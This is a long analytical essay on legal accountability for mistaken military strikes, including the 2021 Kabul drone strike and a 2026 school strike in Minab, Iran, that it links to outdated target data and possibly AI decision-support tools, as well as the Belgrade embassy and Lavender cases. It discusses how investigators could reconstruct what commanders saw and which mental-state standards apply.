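Investigators of the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had hours of video and the strike team's communications. The strike hit a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, three days after a suicide bombing at the airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the car's movements almost stop by stop in a briefing on 17 September, published as US Central Command's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then investigated separately. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), his team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly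 involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews.

Said blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief. The timeline shows this happening.

| Time | What the strike team saw or received | How the team read it | What reviewers found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 36 hours | More than 60 threat reports, with a white Corolla a recurring detail | An attack was imminent and might involve such a car | The threat was real, but this was the wrong car |
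| 08:52 | A white Corolla stops at a compound linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and its occupants collect a bag | The car was connected with the attackers, who had used a computer bag in the airport bombing | The driver was an aid worker |
| About 11:20 | Men unload bags and jugs, as a report arrives that a militant leader is dropping off supplies | The movements matched the report | The compound housed an aid organisation's office |
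| 14:00–15:47 | Men load the boot | The items were explosives | The contents posed no risk to US forces |
| 16:51–16:53 | The car backs into a compound 3 km from the airport | One accomplice was present and no civilians | Ten civilians died |
| After impact | A large fireball | Explosives in the car had gone off | A propane tank behind the car had probably ignited |

Each step looked like confirmation because of the step before it. Even the fireball seemed to vindicate the strike. The day after the strike, General Taylor told reporters that there had been a "significant secondary explosion" (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021).

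McKenzie and Said located the error somewhat differently. McKenzie defended the intelligence on the first compound, from which militants fired rockets the next day, but said the intelligence about the car was wrong. Said thought the mistake lay in linking the intelligence to a particular house and a particular car, which is the human counterpart of a false match in entity resolution. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that he also found that the support teams operating the platforms could add context only through a secure chat.

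A careful review of the footage showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, in what were the most important frames. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that nobody had noticed the child at the time. The video proves that the child was visible, but it took interviews to establish that no one had seen the child. A prosecutor who doubted those interviews would need other evidence, such as a chat message, to prove that someone had.

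Said found no violation of the law of war, but Human Rights Watch (2021) thought the known facts were compelling evidence that the team had failed to take all feasible precautions. McKenzie's briefing offers some support for both views. He told reporters that the strike was not rushed, but also that the team had no time to study the pattern of life around the target. Outsiders cannot easily test either view because the full report is classified. The military released about 25 minutes of the eight hours of footage, according to a summary by Utrecht University. Parts of Central Command's own investigation became public only after lawyers at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sued on behalf of the journalist Azmat Khan.

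### Replay, recomputation and explanation

How much an investigator can prove depends on whether the record lets them replay the screen, recompute the software's output, or explain that output. Explaining it means establishing why the software produced it, from the original sources through each processing step.

| Level | What it requires | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
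| Replay | A saved screen, or the exact content and display settings | What a given user's screen showed at a given minute | Whether the user noticed it, and whether it was true |
| Recomputation | The same inputs, software, settings and, for some models, hardware | That the software produces this output from these inputs, and whether the fault recurs | Why it does so, and whether anyone read the result |
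| Explanation | The sources, the processing steps and usually the ability to run tests | Why the output was wrong, for example because the software counted one report three times | What the commander knew |

Investigators can replay what the commander's screen showed without a working model, and engineers may be able to explain a fault without knowing what was on the screen. Some faults can be explained more fully than others. Ordinary software follows rules that an engineer can read. With a neural network, investigators can change one input at a time and see whether the output changes, which shows them which inputs mattered but not fully how. A model's own written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its output.

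For a charge of ordering a crime, a replay of what the software showed the accused is usually all the evidence needed from the software. The court needs to know what the accused was told and whether they took it in, and the software's internal calculations don't matter to that question unless the accused knew about them. The same applies to superiors accused of failing to prevent or punish crimes, except that the investigator must replay months of reports and briefings rather than one screen.

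Assessing precautions in attack takes more than replay. Replay may show that the commander saw a label with no date, but the investigator must also find out whether the date existed, who or what removed it, and whether staff had time to check. That requires provenance, and therefore at least part of an explanation. Recomputation matters most when the system itself is suspected. If the software makes the same mistake every time it processes an old entry, other strikes may be affected, and investigators will need to question the people who tested or configured it.

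### Whether an opaque model makes responsibility impossible

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article on the Iran war, argues that an officer who approves a machine-generated target verifies nothing, because nobody can inspect the premises of the recommendation. It also argues that the law of war cannot be enforced without a factual basis that someone can state.

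The facts behind a commander's belief are distinct from the inner workings of the source that supplied them. Commanders have always relied on other people, whose inner workings they could not inspect. Crist wrote that reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending "cannot be logically explained", given what the operator's readout must have shown. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person who expects an attack may distort the evidence to fit. That was a reasonable guess, but nobody could confirm it. Crist could still judge the officer who had not looked at his own screen before passing the reports on. Crowe rejected that judgement, but not because the operator's error was unexplained.

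If the screen showed a 94% probability and no sources, an investigator can still establish whether the commander had other grounds for the strike, whether anyone asked for them, and what the commander knew about the system's past errors, all without examining the model's internal workings. If the system was set up so that no one could check its outputs, identifiable people chose to use it that way.

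The article argues more convincingly that people cannot verify enough targets to carry out a thousand strikes a day. But the problem there is too little time per target, which approval logs can prove regardless of how the model works. Opacity is a bigger obstacle in cases against people further from the strike, such as a developer or the official who accepted the system. A court would have to know whether the error came from a defect that person could have found, and this may stay unproved if engineers cannot explain the output.

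### When the system kept nothing

If the targeting system saved no usable record, the investigator has to look for other evidence before anyone considers what a court may infer from the gap. Radio and chat logs are often the best place to start because they contain times and exact words. But they record what people said, which may differ from what they saw, and a message that reached a terminal may have gone unread. After the Vincennes shootdown, the British warship HMS Beaver handed over recordings of the radio warnings to Flight 655. These proved that the Vincennes had sent the warnings, but not that the pilot had heard them, and Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening on that frequency.

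Archived imagery shows what was there, sometimes in more detail than the commander had. An analyst who can pause, enlarge and replay a video will find things that a tired team watching it live would miss, as with the child in Kabul. The investigator should therefore view the footage at least once at its original speed and resolution, on a similar screen. A satellite image taken in the morning also may not show who was in the building that afternoon.

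Screenshots come closest to replaying what the commander saw, but they depend on what someone chose to capture and when. An officer may capture the screen that supports the strike and not the one with the warning, or take the screenshot after the display has updated. The original file, with its creation time and account name, is far better evidence than a copy pasted into a slide. Film requires the same caution. Cox mentions a camera crew aboard the Vincennes whose footage shows shouting and confusion. That footage is good evidence of the atmosphere but much weaker evidence of what any particular display showed.

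Neighbouring systems can confirm facts about the target. No other ship had data tapes of Flight 655, but crew members of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, which matched the Vincennes tapes. But it is risky to assume that one unit knew what the other knew. The captain of the Sides concluded the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't pass this on because he assumed the more advanced cruiser had a better picture.

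Witnesses are usually the only evidence left, and agreement among them can be misleading. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the operator who reported a descent. Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently, and many of them were listening to the same internal circuits. Four witnesses who heard the same mistaken report should count as one source, just as three copied database entries should. Before counting agreement, the investigator should ask each witness whether the figure came from a readout, a headset or a colleague's shout.

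## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a US Tomahawk strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during lessons. The school is next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects its political system. American target data still listed the school as part of that compound. The Pentagon released enough about the Vincennes and Kabul cases for outsiders to follow how the commanders decided, though it released somewhat less about Kabul. It has released no findings on Minab, so the public knows little about what the person who approved the school as a target saw on screen.

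### The strike and its victims

American responsibility is well established, although the government has not formally accepted it. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and no other country in the war uses the missile. People who knew the military's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the United States had hit the school because of a targeting mistake. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in late June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe US forces were responsible.

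The number of missiles that hit the school is less clear. Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer writing for the legal forum Just Security, describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them, and the second missile struck that room. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) counts two missiles, and in July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number as unknown. The number matters legally because the duty to suspend an attack continues between missiles. If someone released a later missile after seeing the first one land, investigators have a second operating picture to reconstruct.

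Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cites Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, and *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gives at least 165. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. That count includes 73 boys, although most news reports describe a girls' school. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also gives at least 156, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed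 war crimes* (YAC News, 2026). The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available because it is itemised, but in July the Inquirer could find no complete list of the dead.

### The building and the target data

The school building was once part of the naval compound, and anyone with satellite images can check its history. The New York Times dated its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, and Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites images that show a wall going up between February and September 2016. The site also lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, a playing field marked out on the asphalt, and blue and pink paint on its walls. Reuters found that the school had been visible online for years. The exact date the school opened on the site is uncertain.

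The account of the target data comes mostly from anonymous sources. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had given Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the building as military, and that Central Command officers created the coordinates from this outdated data. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reported the same cause from its own sources. If these accounts are correct, the missile hit its intended target.

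The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

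| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is still inside the naval compound | Satellite images |
| 2016 | A wall separates it from the base | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst flags the change, but the note does not reach the target database | Press account of the investigation |
| Before the strike | The DIA supplies the old label, and Central Command creates coordinates | Unnamed officials |
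| 28 February 2026 | The strike hits the school | Images and video, with unnamed officials on US responsibility |

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, three years after the wall went up. If both dates are right, the age of the imagery cannot fully explain the mistake, because even the old images showed a building cut off from the base, and the military label is older than the images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, offers a likely reason why reviewers missed the wall. They would have had little cause to doubt the label unless they compared newer images with older ones.

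Several people should have caught the error. Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them, and intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional step called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody outside the military knows whether Central Command carried it out. A military lawyer who reviewed the file would not necessarily have caught the error, because, as Orenstein points out, a legal review that starts from the wrong label will approve a strike on the wrong building.

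The United States had made a similar mistake without a language model in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

### An investigation the public has not seen

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then ordered an administrative inquiry known as a 15-6, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). A general from outside the command led the inquiry. A 15-6 usually gathers sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action.

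Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that the third stage of the damage assessment had not begun by early July. In this stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Sources told CNN that its absence was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official said that the 15-6 inquiry was meant to supersede it, and that the case needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. The need for independence is a fair reason to keep the DIA from judging its own data, but one of CNN's sources said the review could have run alongside the inquiry and supplied evidence without assigning fault. Sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so only a handful of officers could read them.

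The general submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress in July. That month Trump told Fox News, "I don’t think there can be a conclusive report". In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

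### Human error and the part played by software

In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Investigators had considered AI models and data-processing programs among the possible causes. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, also blamed the analysts who compile target lists. They thought the compound had probably been on such a list long before the war, since the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Their account is plausible for a fixed naval base, but much of it describes how targeting normally works rather than what anyone saw in this case.

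In October, by contrast, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and "an overreliance on AI". This report deserves more weight than the March comments because it describes a nearly finished investigation, but the public has only a second-hand summary, which does not identify the software or the people who relied on it.

Human error and overreliance on AI may both have contributed to the strike. People created the military label and left it in place years before the Maven Smart System could have shown it to anyone. Officers may later have accepted the label because it came through a system they trusted. Orenstein suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have passed the old label into the strike plan "with a false aura of analytical confidence", but nobody has published evidence that this happened.

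Reports that the military used AI heavily in the campaign do not show that the software suggested the school as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says the model does not directly create targets.

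Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Albergotti argues that software could have prevented the deaths, because a program that compares satellite images over time might have detected the new wall. Reviewers who saw something odd could ask for that kind of analysis, but it is unclear whether anyone did. This is a good argument for better software, but it also strengthens the case against the planners, because the comparison was a feasible precaution if it was available and there was time to run it.

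### The warnings about old intelligence

On 7 July, CNN (2026) reported that senior commanders had "bypassed warnings" that the military's information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated, and had then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. CNN cited three sources familiar with the decision-making, two of whom said the commanders had acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and indicated that the old intelligence needed to be verified again. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

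If the report is true, it is the most important public evidence about what commanders knew. But "bypassed" could describe several different acts. A commander might have read an alert about this building and overruled it, staff might have dismissed hundreds of alerts together before the list reached the commander, or someone senior might have waived the checks for the whole campaign. Summaries of CNN's story also differ on what form the warnings took. Common Dreams describes officials receiving messages about the outdated intelligence, while The New Arab describes alerts inside a platform. The difference matters because an officer may never have opened the page that held an alert.

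A commander who sees an alert that an entry is old learns that the building may have changed. The analyst noted in 2019 that this one had changed, but according to the Los Angeles Times the note never reached commanders. On the public evidence, they may have known they were taking a risk with old data without knowing that the target was a school.

### Violation, recklessness and crime

The main legal commentaries appeared in March and April, before CNN reported the warnings. They largely agree that the United States probably failed to take feasible precautions. Orenstein doubts that planners did everything feasible, since they attacked a fixed site using data that were years out of date. Unclassified satellite images showed the site's civilian use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says the preliminary findings show a violation that cannot be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

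They disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime. Orenstein thinks a prosecution under the Rome Statute is unlikely to succeed, because the Statute requires knowledge and nobody involved appears to have known that the building was a school. He also doubts that a case based on command responsibility would succeed, but he applies the Statute's test for civilian superiors instead of the less demanding one for military commanders. Even the military test requires a crime by a subordinate, which is a serious obstacle if everyone believed the label.

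Orenstein sees dereliction of duty, an offence under article 92 of the American military code, as a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the accused meant to hit a school. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who left the database uncorrected.

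Kumar argues in the legal publication Lawfare that recklessness may be enough for a war crime. She relies on the ICRC's study of customary law and on the Yugoslavia tribunal, which held in the Galić case that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". She concedes that not all experts agree, and that the American military generally reads "willfully" to mean deliberately. Human Rights Watch also defines war crimes to include reckless conduct, but Kumar is its crisis advocacy director, so the two readings are not independent. But on 2 April more than 100 international law experts based in the United States also said the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

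Marta Bo goes furthest, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She accepts that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failure here was so obvious that it would be difficult to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. This infers too quickly what the staff saw from what was visible. A current photograph makes the playground obvious, but an officer who had an old image and a target labelled as military may not have thought about a school at all. That would be negligence, perhaps gross negligence, but recklessness requires some awareness of the risk.

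Bo argues more convincingly that if planners fed old data into a decision-support system that could flag the data's age or request newer imagery, failing to configure it to do so would itself breach the duty of precaution. The people who set up the system would then be responsible, as well as those who used it on the day.

CNN's report supports Kumar and Bo's argument more than Orenstein's, because a commander who overrode a warning about this target would have been aware of a risk. Orenstein does make an exception for commanders who were specifically warned of the misclassification, but a warning about the age of the data is less specific than that.

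Kumar also cites a ProPublica investigation which found that Hegseth had dismantled 90% of the military's teams for reducing civilian harm, and she suggests that weakening such safeguards could itself be evidence of recklessness. The link to Minab is speculative, because nobody has shown that one of those teams would have checked this target. Kumar doubts that the 15-6 inquiry will consider war crimes. After US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found breaches of the law of armed conflict but said that "war crimes" typically meant intentional acts.

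The UN mission reached a firmer conclusion in September, rejecting the possibility that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It considered leaving the target database uncorrected worse than "mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding does not identify anyone who knew the building was a school.

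### What remains unknown about the operating picture

Nobody has said publicly whether the targeting system kept logs or screen images from the approval of this target. Without them, investigators would have to rely on interviews to answer most of these questions:

- Did the commander's screen show the date when someone had last verified the building, and could the commander tell that date from the date of a routine database update?
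- Which people saw the warnings about old intelligence? Did any warning name this building, and did someone dismiss it individually or along with many others?
- Did Maven propose or rank this target? If it gave a score, did the calculation take the age of the data into account?
- Did anyone use a language model to summarise the target file, and did the summary leave out a date or a doubt that was in the documents?
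- Could anyone preparing or approving the strike open the tool that held the analyst's note from 2019, and how long would a search have taken?
- Did anyone see the result of the first impact before another missile was released, and was there still time to stop it?

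## Judging the person who gave the order

The public does not know what the commander who approved the Minab strike had on screen. A court that did know would still have to decide which offence, if any, the commander committed. It would establish what the target was and what the commander believed it was. If the belief was wrong, the court would ask whether the commander held it honestly, whether a reasonable commander would have shared it, and whether staff could feasibly have checked further. Criminal charges depend mainly on whether the belief was honest, while discipline and claims against the state depend more on whether it was reasonable and whether further checks were feasible.

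### The target and the order

Whether a target was civilian or military depends on what it was when the weapon hit. Investigators can usually establish that from rubble, patient records, neighbours' accounts and satellite images, without the targeting software. In the hypothetical case, the clinic listed as a weapons store was a civilian building. If it had held rockets and no patients, nobody would have committed the crime of attacking a civilian object, however careless the approval.

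The prosecutor must also show that the accused ordered the attack. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court for crimes committed in the wars of the 1990s, developed a detailed test for this. The order need not take any particular form, and judges can infer it from the circumstances. In the Blaškić appeal of 2004, the judges held that it is enough to give an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out, even if the accused did not want the crime.

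Clicking "approve" counts as giving an instruction if the commander knows that an aircrew will act on it. It is harder to prove that the commander expected a crime. If the commander and the aircrew all believe that the building is a weapons store, none of them expects one.

Commanders often receive targets from a higher headquarters. Under article 33 of the International Criminal Court's Statute, a person who carried out an unlawful order has a defence only if they were legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to hit a building listed in the file as a weapons store could meet all three conditions. The defence covers only orders from a government or a superior, so a commander who struck the clinic because the software recommended it would have to plead mistake instead.

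### Knowledge, recklessness and mistake

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, which apply differently to conduct, consequences and circumstances. The commander must have meant to launch the attack, and must have either meant to cause its consequences or known that they "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A case about a false label usually depends on whether the commander was aware of a circumstance, namely that the building was a clinic.

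The word "will" leaves little room for recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A commander who thinks "this might be a clinic" is aware only of a possibility, and the article requires more. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, also reads war crimes concerning the conduct of hostilities as requiring direct intent. She cites the International Criminal Court's 2008 decision to confirm charges against two Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui.

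Article 32 can excuse even a careless mistake of fact, so the reasonableness of a belief matters only as evidence of whether the commander sincerely held it. Judges will find it harder to accept that an absurd belief was sincere. The article gives less protection to mistakes of law. A commander who knew that a building was a clinic, but thought that treating wounded fighters made it a lawful target, could not usually rely on that error.

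The ICTY set a lower threshold in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, while its troops shelled the city and sniped at its inhabitants. According to the judgment summary, a person must attack civilians "wilfully" to commit the crime, and wilfulness includes recklessness but not mere negligence. The tribunal's appeals judges later agreed, in a decision that the Case Matrix Network reproduces.

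Two parts of the Galić test are hard to reconcile. The prosecution must show that the accused was aware of the victims' civilian status, but where that status was in doubt, it must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The most coherent reading treats the reasonable-person test as a test for recklessness. A commander who notices a real doubt and resolves it with a belief that no reasonable person could hold has knowingly taken the risk that the victim is a civilian, while one who never noticed any reason for doubt has been negligent at most.

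To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the Galić judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. To convict, they also required proof that the accused knew the circumstances that made such casualties likely. They found one shelling disproportionate even though it had killed or injured as many soldiers as civilians, because the civilian harm expected when the attackers planned it was clearly excessive.

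In the clinic case, charging the separate crime of attacking a hospital or similar protected building instead would probably not make a conviction easier. A commentary from the Case Matrix Network suggests that recklessness may not be enough for that crime under the Rome Statute, because the Statute refers to intentionally directing an attack.

The same state of mind can therefore lead to different results:

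| The commander's state of mind | Attacking civilians, Rome Statute | Attacking civilians, ICTY | Duty of precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the building was a clinic | Mental element met | Mental element met | Breached |
| Saw a serious risk that it was civilian and struck without an available check | Probably not met | Probably met | Breached |
| Honestly believed it was a weapons store, but carelessly skipped an easy check | Not met | Not met | Probably breached |
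| Honestly believed it was a weapons store after every feasible check | Not met | Not met | Not breached |

A commander who carelessly trusts an old label can thus escape conviction under both criminal standards but still be removed from command, and the state may owe compensation. The ICTY closed in 2017, but national courts can still draw on its reading of customary law.

### Facts as they appeared at the time

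The leading authority on judging a commander's mistaken belief is the Hostages case, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German generals. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, led an army that retreated from Finland into Norway in late 1944, pursued by Soviet troops. His men evacuated the Norwegian province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports to keep the enemy from using them. The Soviet forces did not follow as far as he had expected, and with hindsight the destruction may have been unnecessary.

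The judges acquitted Rendulic on this charge. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records that they felt obliged to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They concluded that he might have erred but had acted "within the limits of honest judgment".

The Rendulic rule protects a commander only if he weighed the available facts, so simply claiming to have been mistaken is not enough. The judges said the accused must have considered "all the factors and existing possibilities", and they examined what Rendulic had known. Several land routes were open to the Soviet army, and it had ships that could land troops behind him. Extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he could not easily have learned more. The judges concluded that these conditions gave him sufficient grounds for his belief.

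They also had physical evidence of what he believed. Gun emplacements and foxholes, still visible years later, confirmed that his army had expected an attack. A commander who approves a strike from a screen leaves no comparable physical evidence. Unless someone saved the screen or wrote down the reasons, the court has little besides the commander's own account of how the situation appeared.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

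A false label on a target may come from someone other than the person who gave the order, as it did in 1999 when NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) examined the bombing in a report that the tribunal published in 2000.

An intelligence officer had the agency's street address and three maps, none of which showed its headquarters or the embassy's current location. The officer estimated the headquarters' position using land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate location and are unsuitable for aerial targeting. Reviewers then compared the target's coordinates with information that an analyst had already put in the database. The committee called this process "circular" because this check could not reveal the original error. Late in the process,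 an intelligence officer began to suspect that it was the wrong building, but the concern never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

The committee recommended against a criminal investigation. It thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility for receiving the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to pursue senior leaders "because they were provided with wrong information by officials of another agency". Amnesty International (2000) reports that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the UN Security Council in June 2000 that she accepted the recommendation. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and injured.

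The report has less authority than a judgment. The committee worked mainly from public documents, tended to trust NATO's press statements, and spoke to nobody who had directed the campaign or flown in it. NATO gave only general answers when the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents. The committee's reasoning covers the aircrew and the senior leaders, but it does not consider whether the people who located and reviewed the target had been reckless.

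### Whether software output deserves the same trust

There is a good case for extending the Belgrade reasoning to software. A commander cannot rebuild a fused database, just as a pilot cannot redo the CIA's map work, and no army could function if every officer had to verify everything personally. If a system has passed realistic tests and has been right about similar targets before, a commander has good reason to believe its output. The committee also noted that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate.

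But the leaders in the embassy case had relied on officials. A commander can ask an official how old a report is or how confident they are, and can expect the agency to hold the official to account. A figure of 94% comes with neither the answers nor the accountability unless someone has built the software to supply the underlying evidence. The commander's headquarters may also have chosen the databases and settings that produced the error, in which case no other agency is to blame. The committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate information about targets, and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify those targets.

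A court should therefore give a software output no more weight than it would give a human source with the same record on the same kind of question. A detector's reliability at finding tanks in open desert is little reason to trust its output about who uses a building in a town. Bo points out that an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in new circumstances, and that without statistics on human targeting errors it is hard to say whether software does better. To judge a commander's reliance on software, investigators need to know what the screen showed and to have the test results, training material and reports of earlier errors that the commander had seen.

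### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations of uncritical reliance concern two Israeli systems in Gaza. Gospel marks buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people, according to Common Dreams' summary of the original reporting. The journalist Yuval Abraham published that reporting in two sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. His April 2024 account of Lavender relied on multiple sources within Israeli intelligence (Fortune, 2024).

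These sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which one source described human reviewers as often only a "rubber stamp". They normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the person was male. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the investigation also reported that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an Israeli intelligence officer, quoted by Middle East Eye, who said that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

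The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Its rules require that analysts "conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools serve a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. In November 2023, it had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database.

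The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent examination while some of its units spend 20 seconds on each name. The anonymous sources describe what they saw in particular places, and the military's statement describes what its analysts must do. Timestamped approval logs and records of which files each reviewer opened would show how often reviewers followed the rule.

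If the 10% figure is right and commanders knew it, it matters more for a list than for one name. A reviewer who considers a single person can think it 90% likely that the identification is correct. Suppose a commander approves 20 names together and the errors are independent of one another. The probability that all 20 are correct is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The chance of at least one error is thus 88%. With 50 names it is above 99%, and the commander can be practically certain that the list contains an error without knowing which name is wrong. If the people wrongly listed are civilians, the prosecutor can argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the commander meant to attack fighters, and that the Rome Statute requires civilians to be the intended object of the attack. Recklessness under the ICTY's standard would be much easier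 to prove. No court has had to choose between these arguments. Bo found no prosecutions up to 2025 for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems.

### Whether the approval was a real check

An approval is a real check if the reviewer had the power to refuse and looked at something that could have revealed an error. In May 1999 a NATO pilot attacked what earlier intelligence had identified as a military camp and command post near the village of Koriša in Kosovo. The pilot had to identify the target visually and, at about 23:30, saw the silhouettes of vehicles, which NATO treated as confirmation. The attack killed as many as 87 civilians, mainly refugees. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the evidence too contradictory to show a crime. But the visual check was weak whether or not the site was a military camp, because vehicle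 silhouettes at night could equally have belonged to displaced families.

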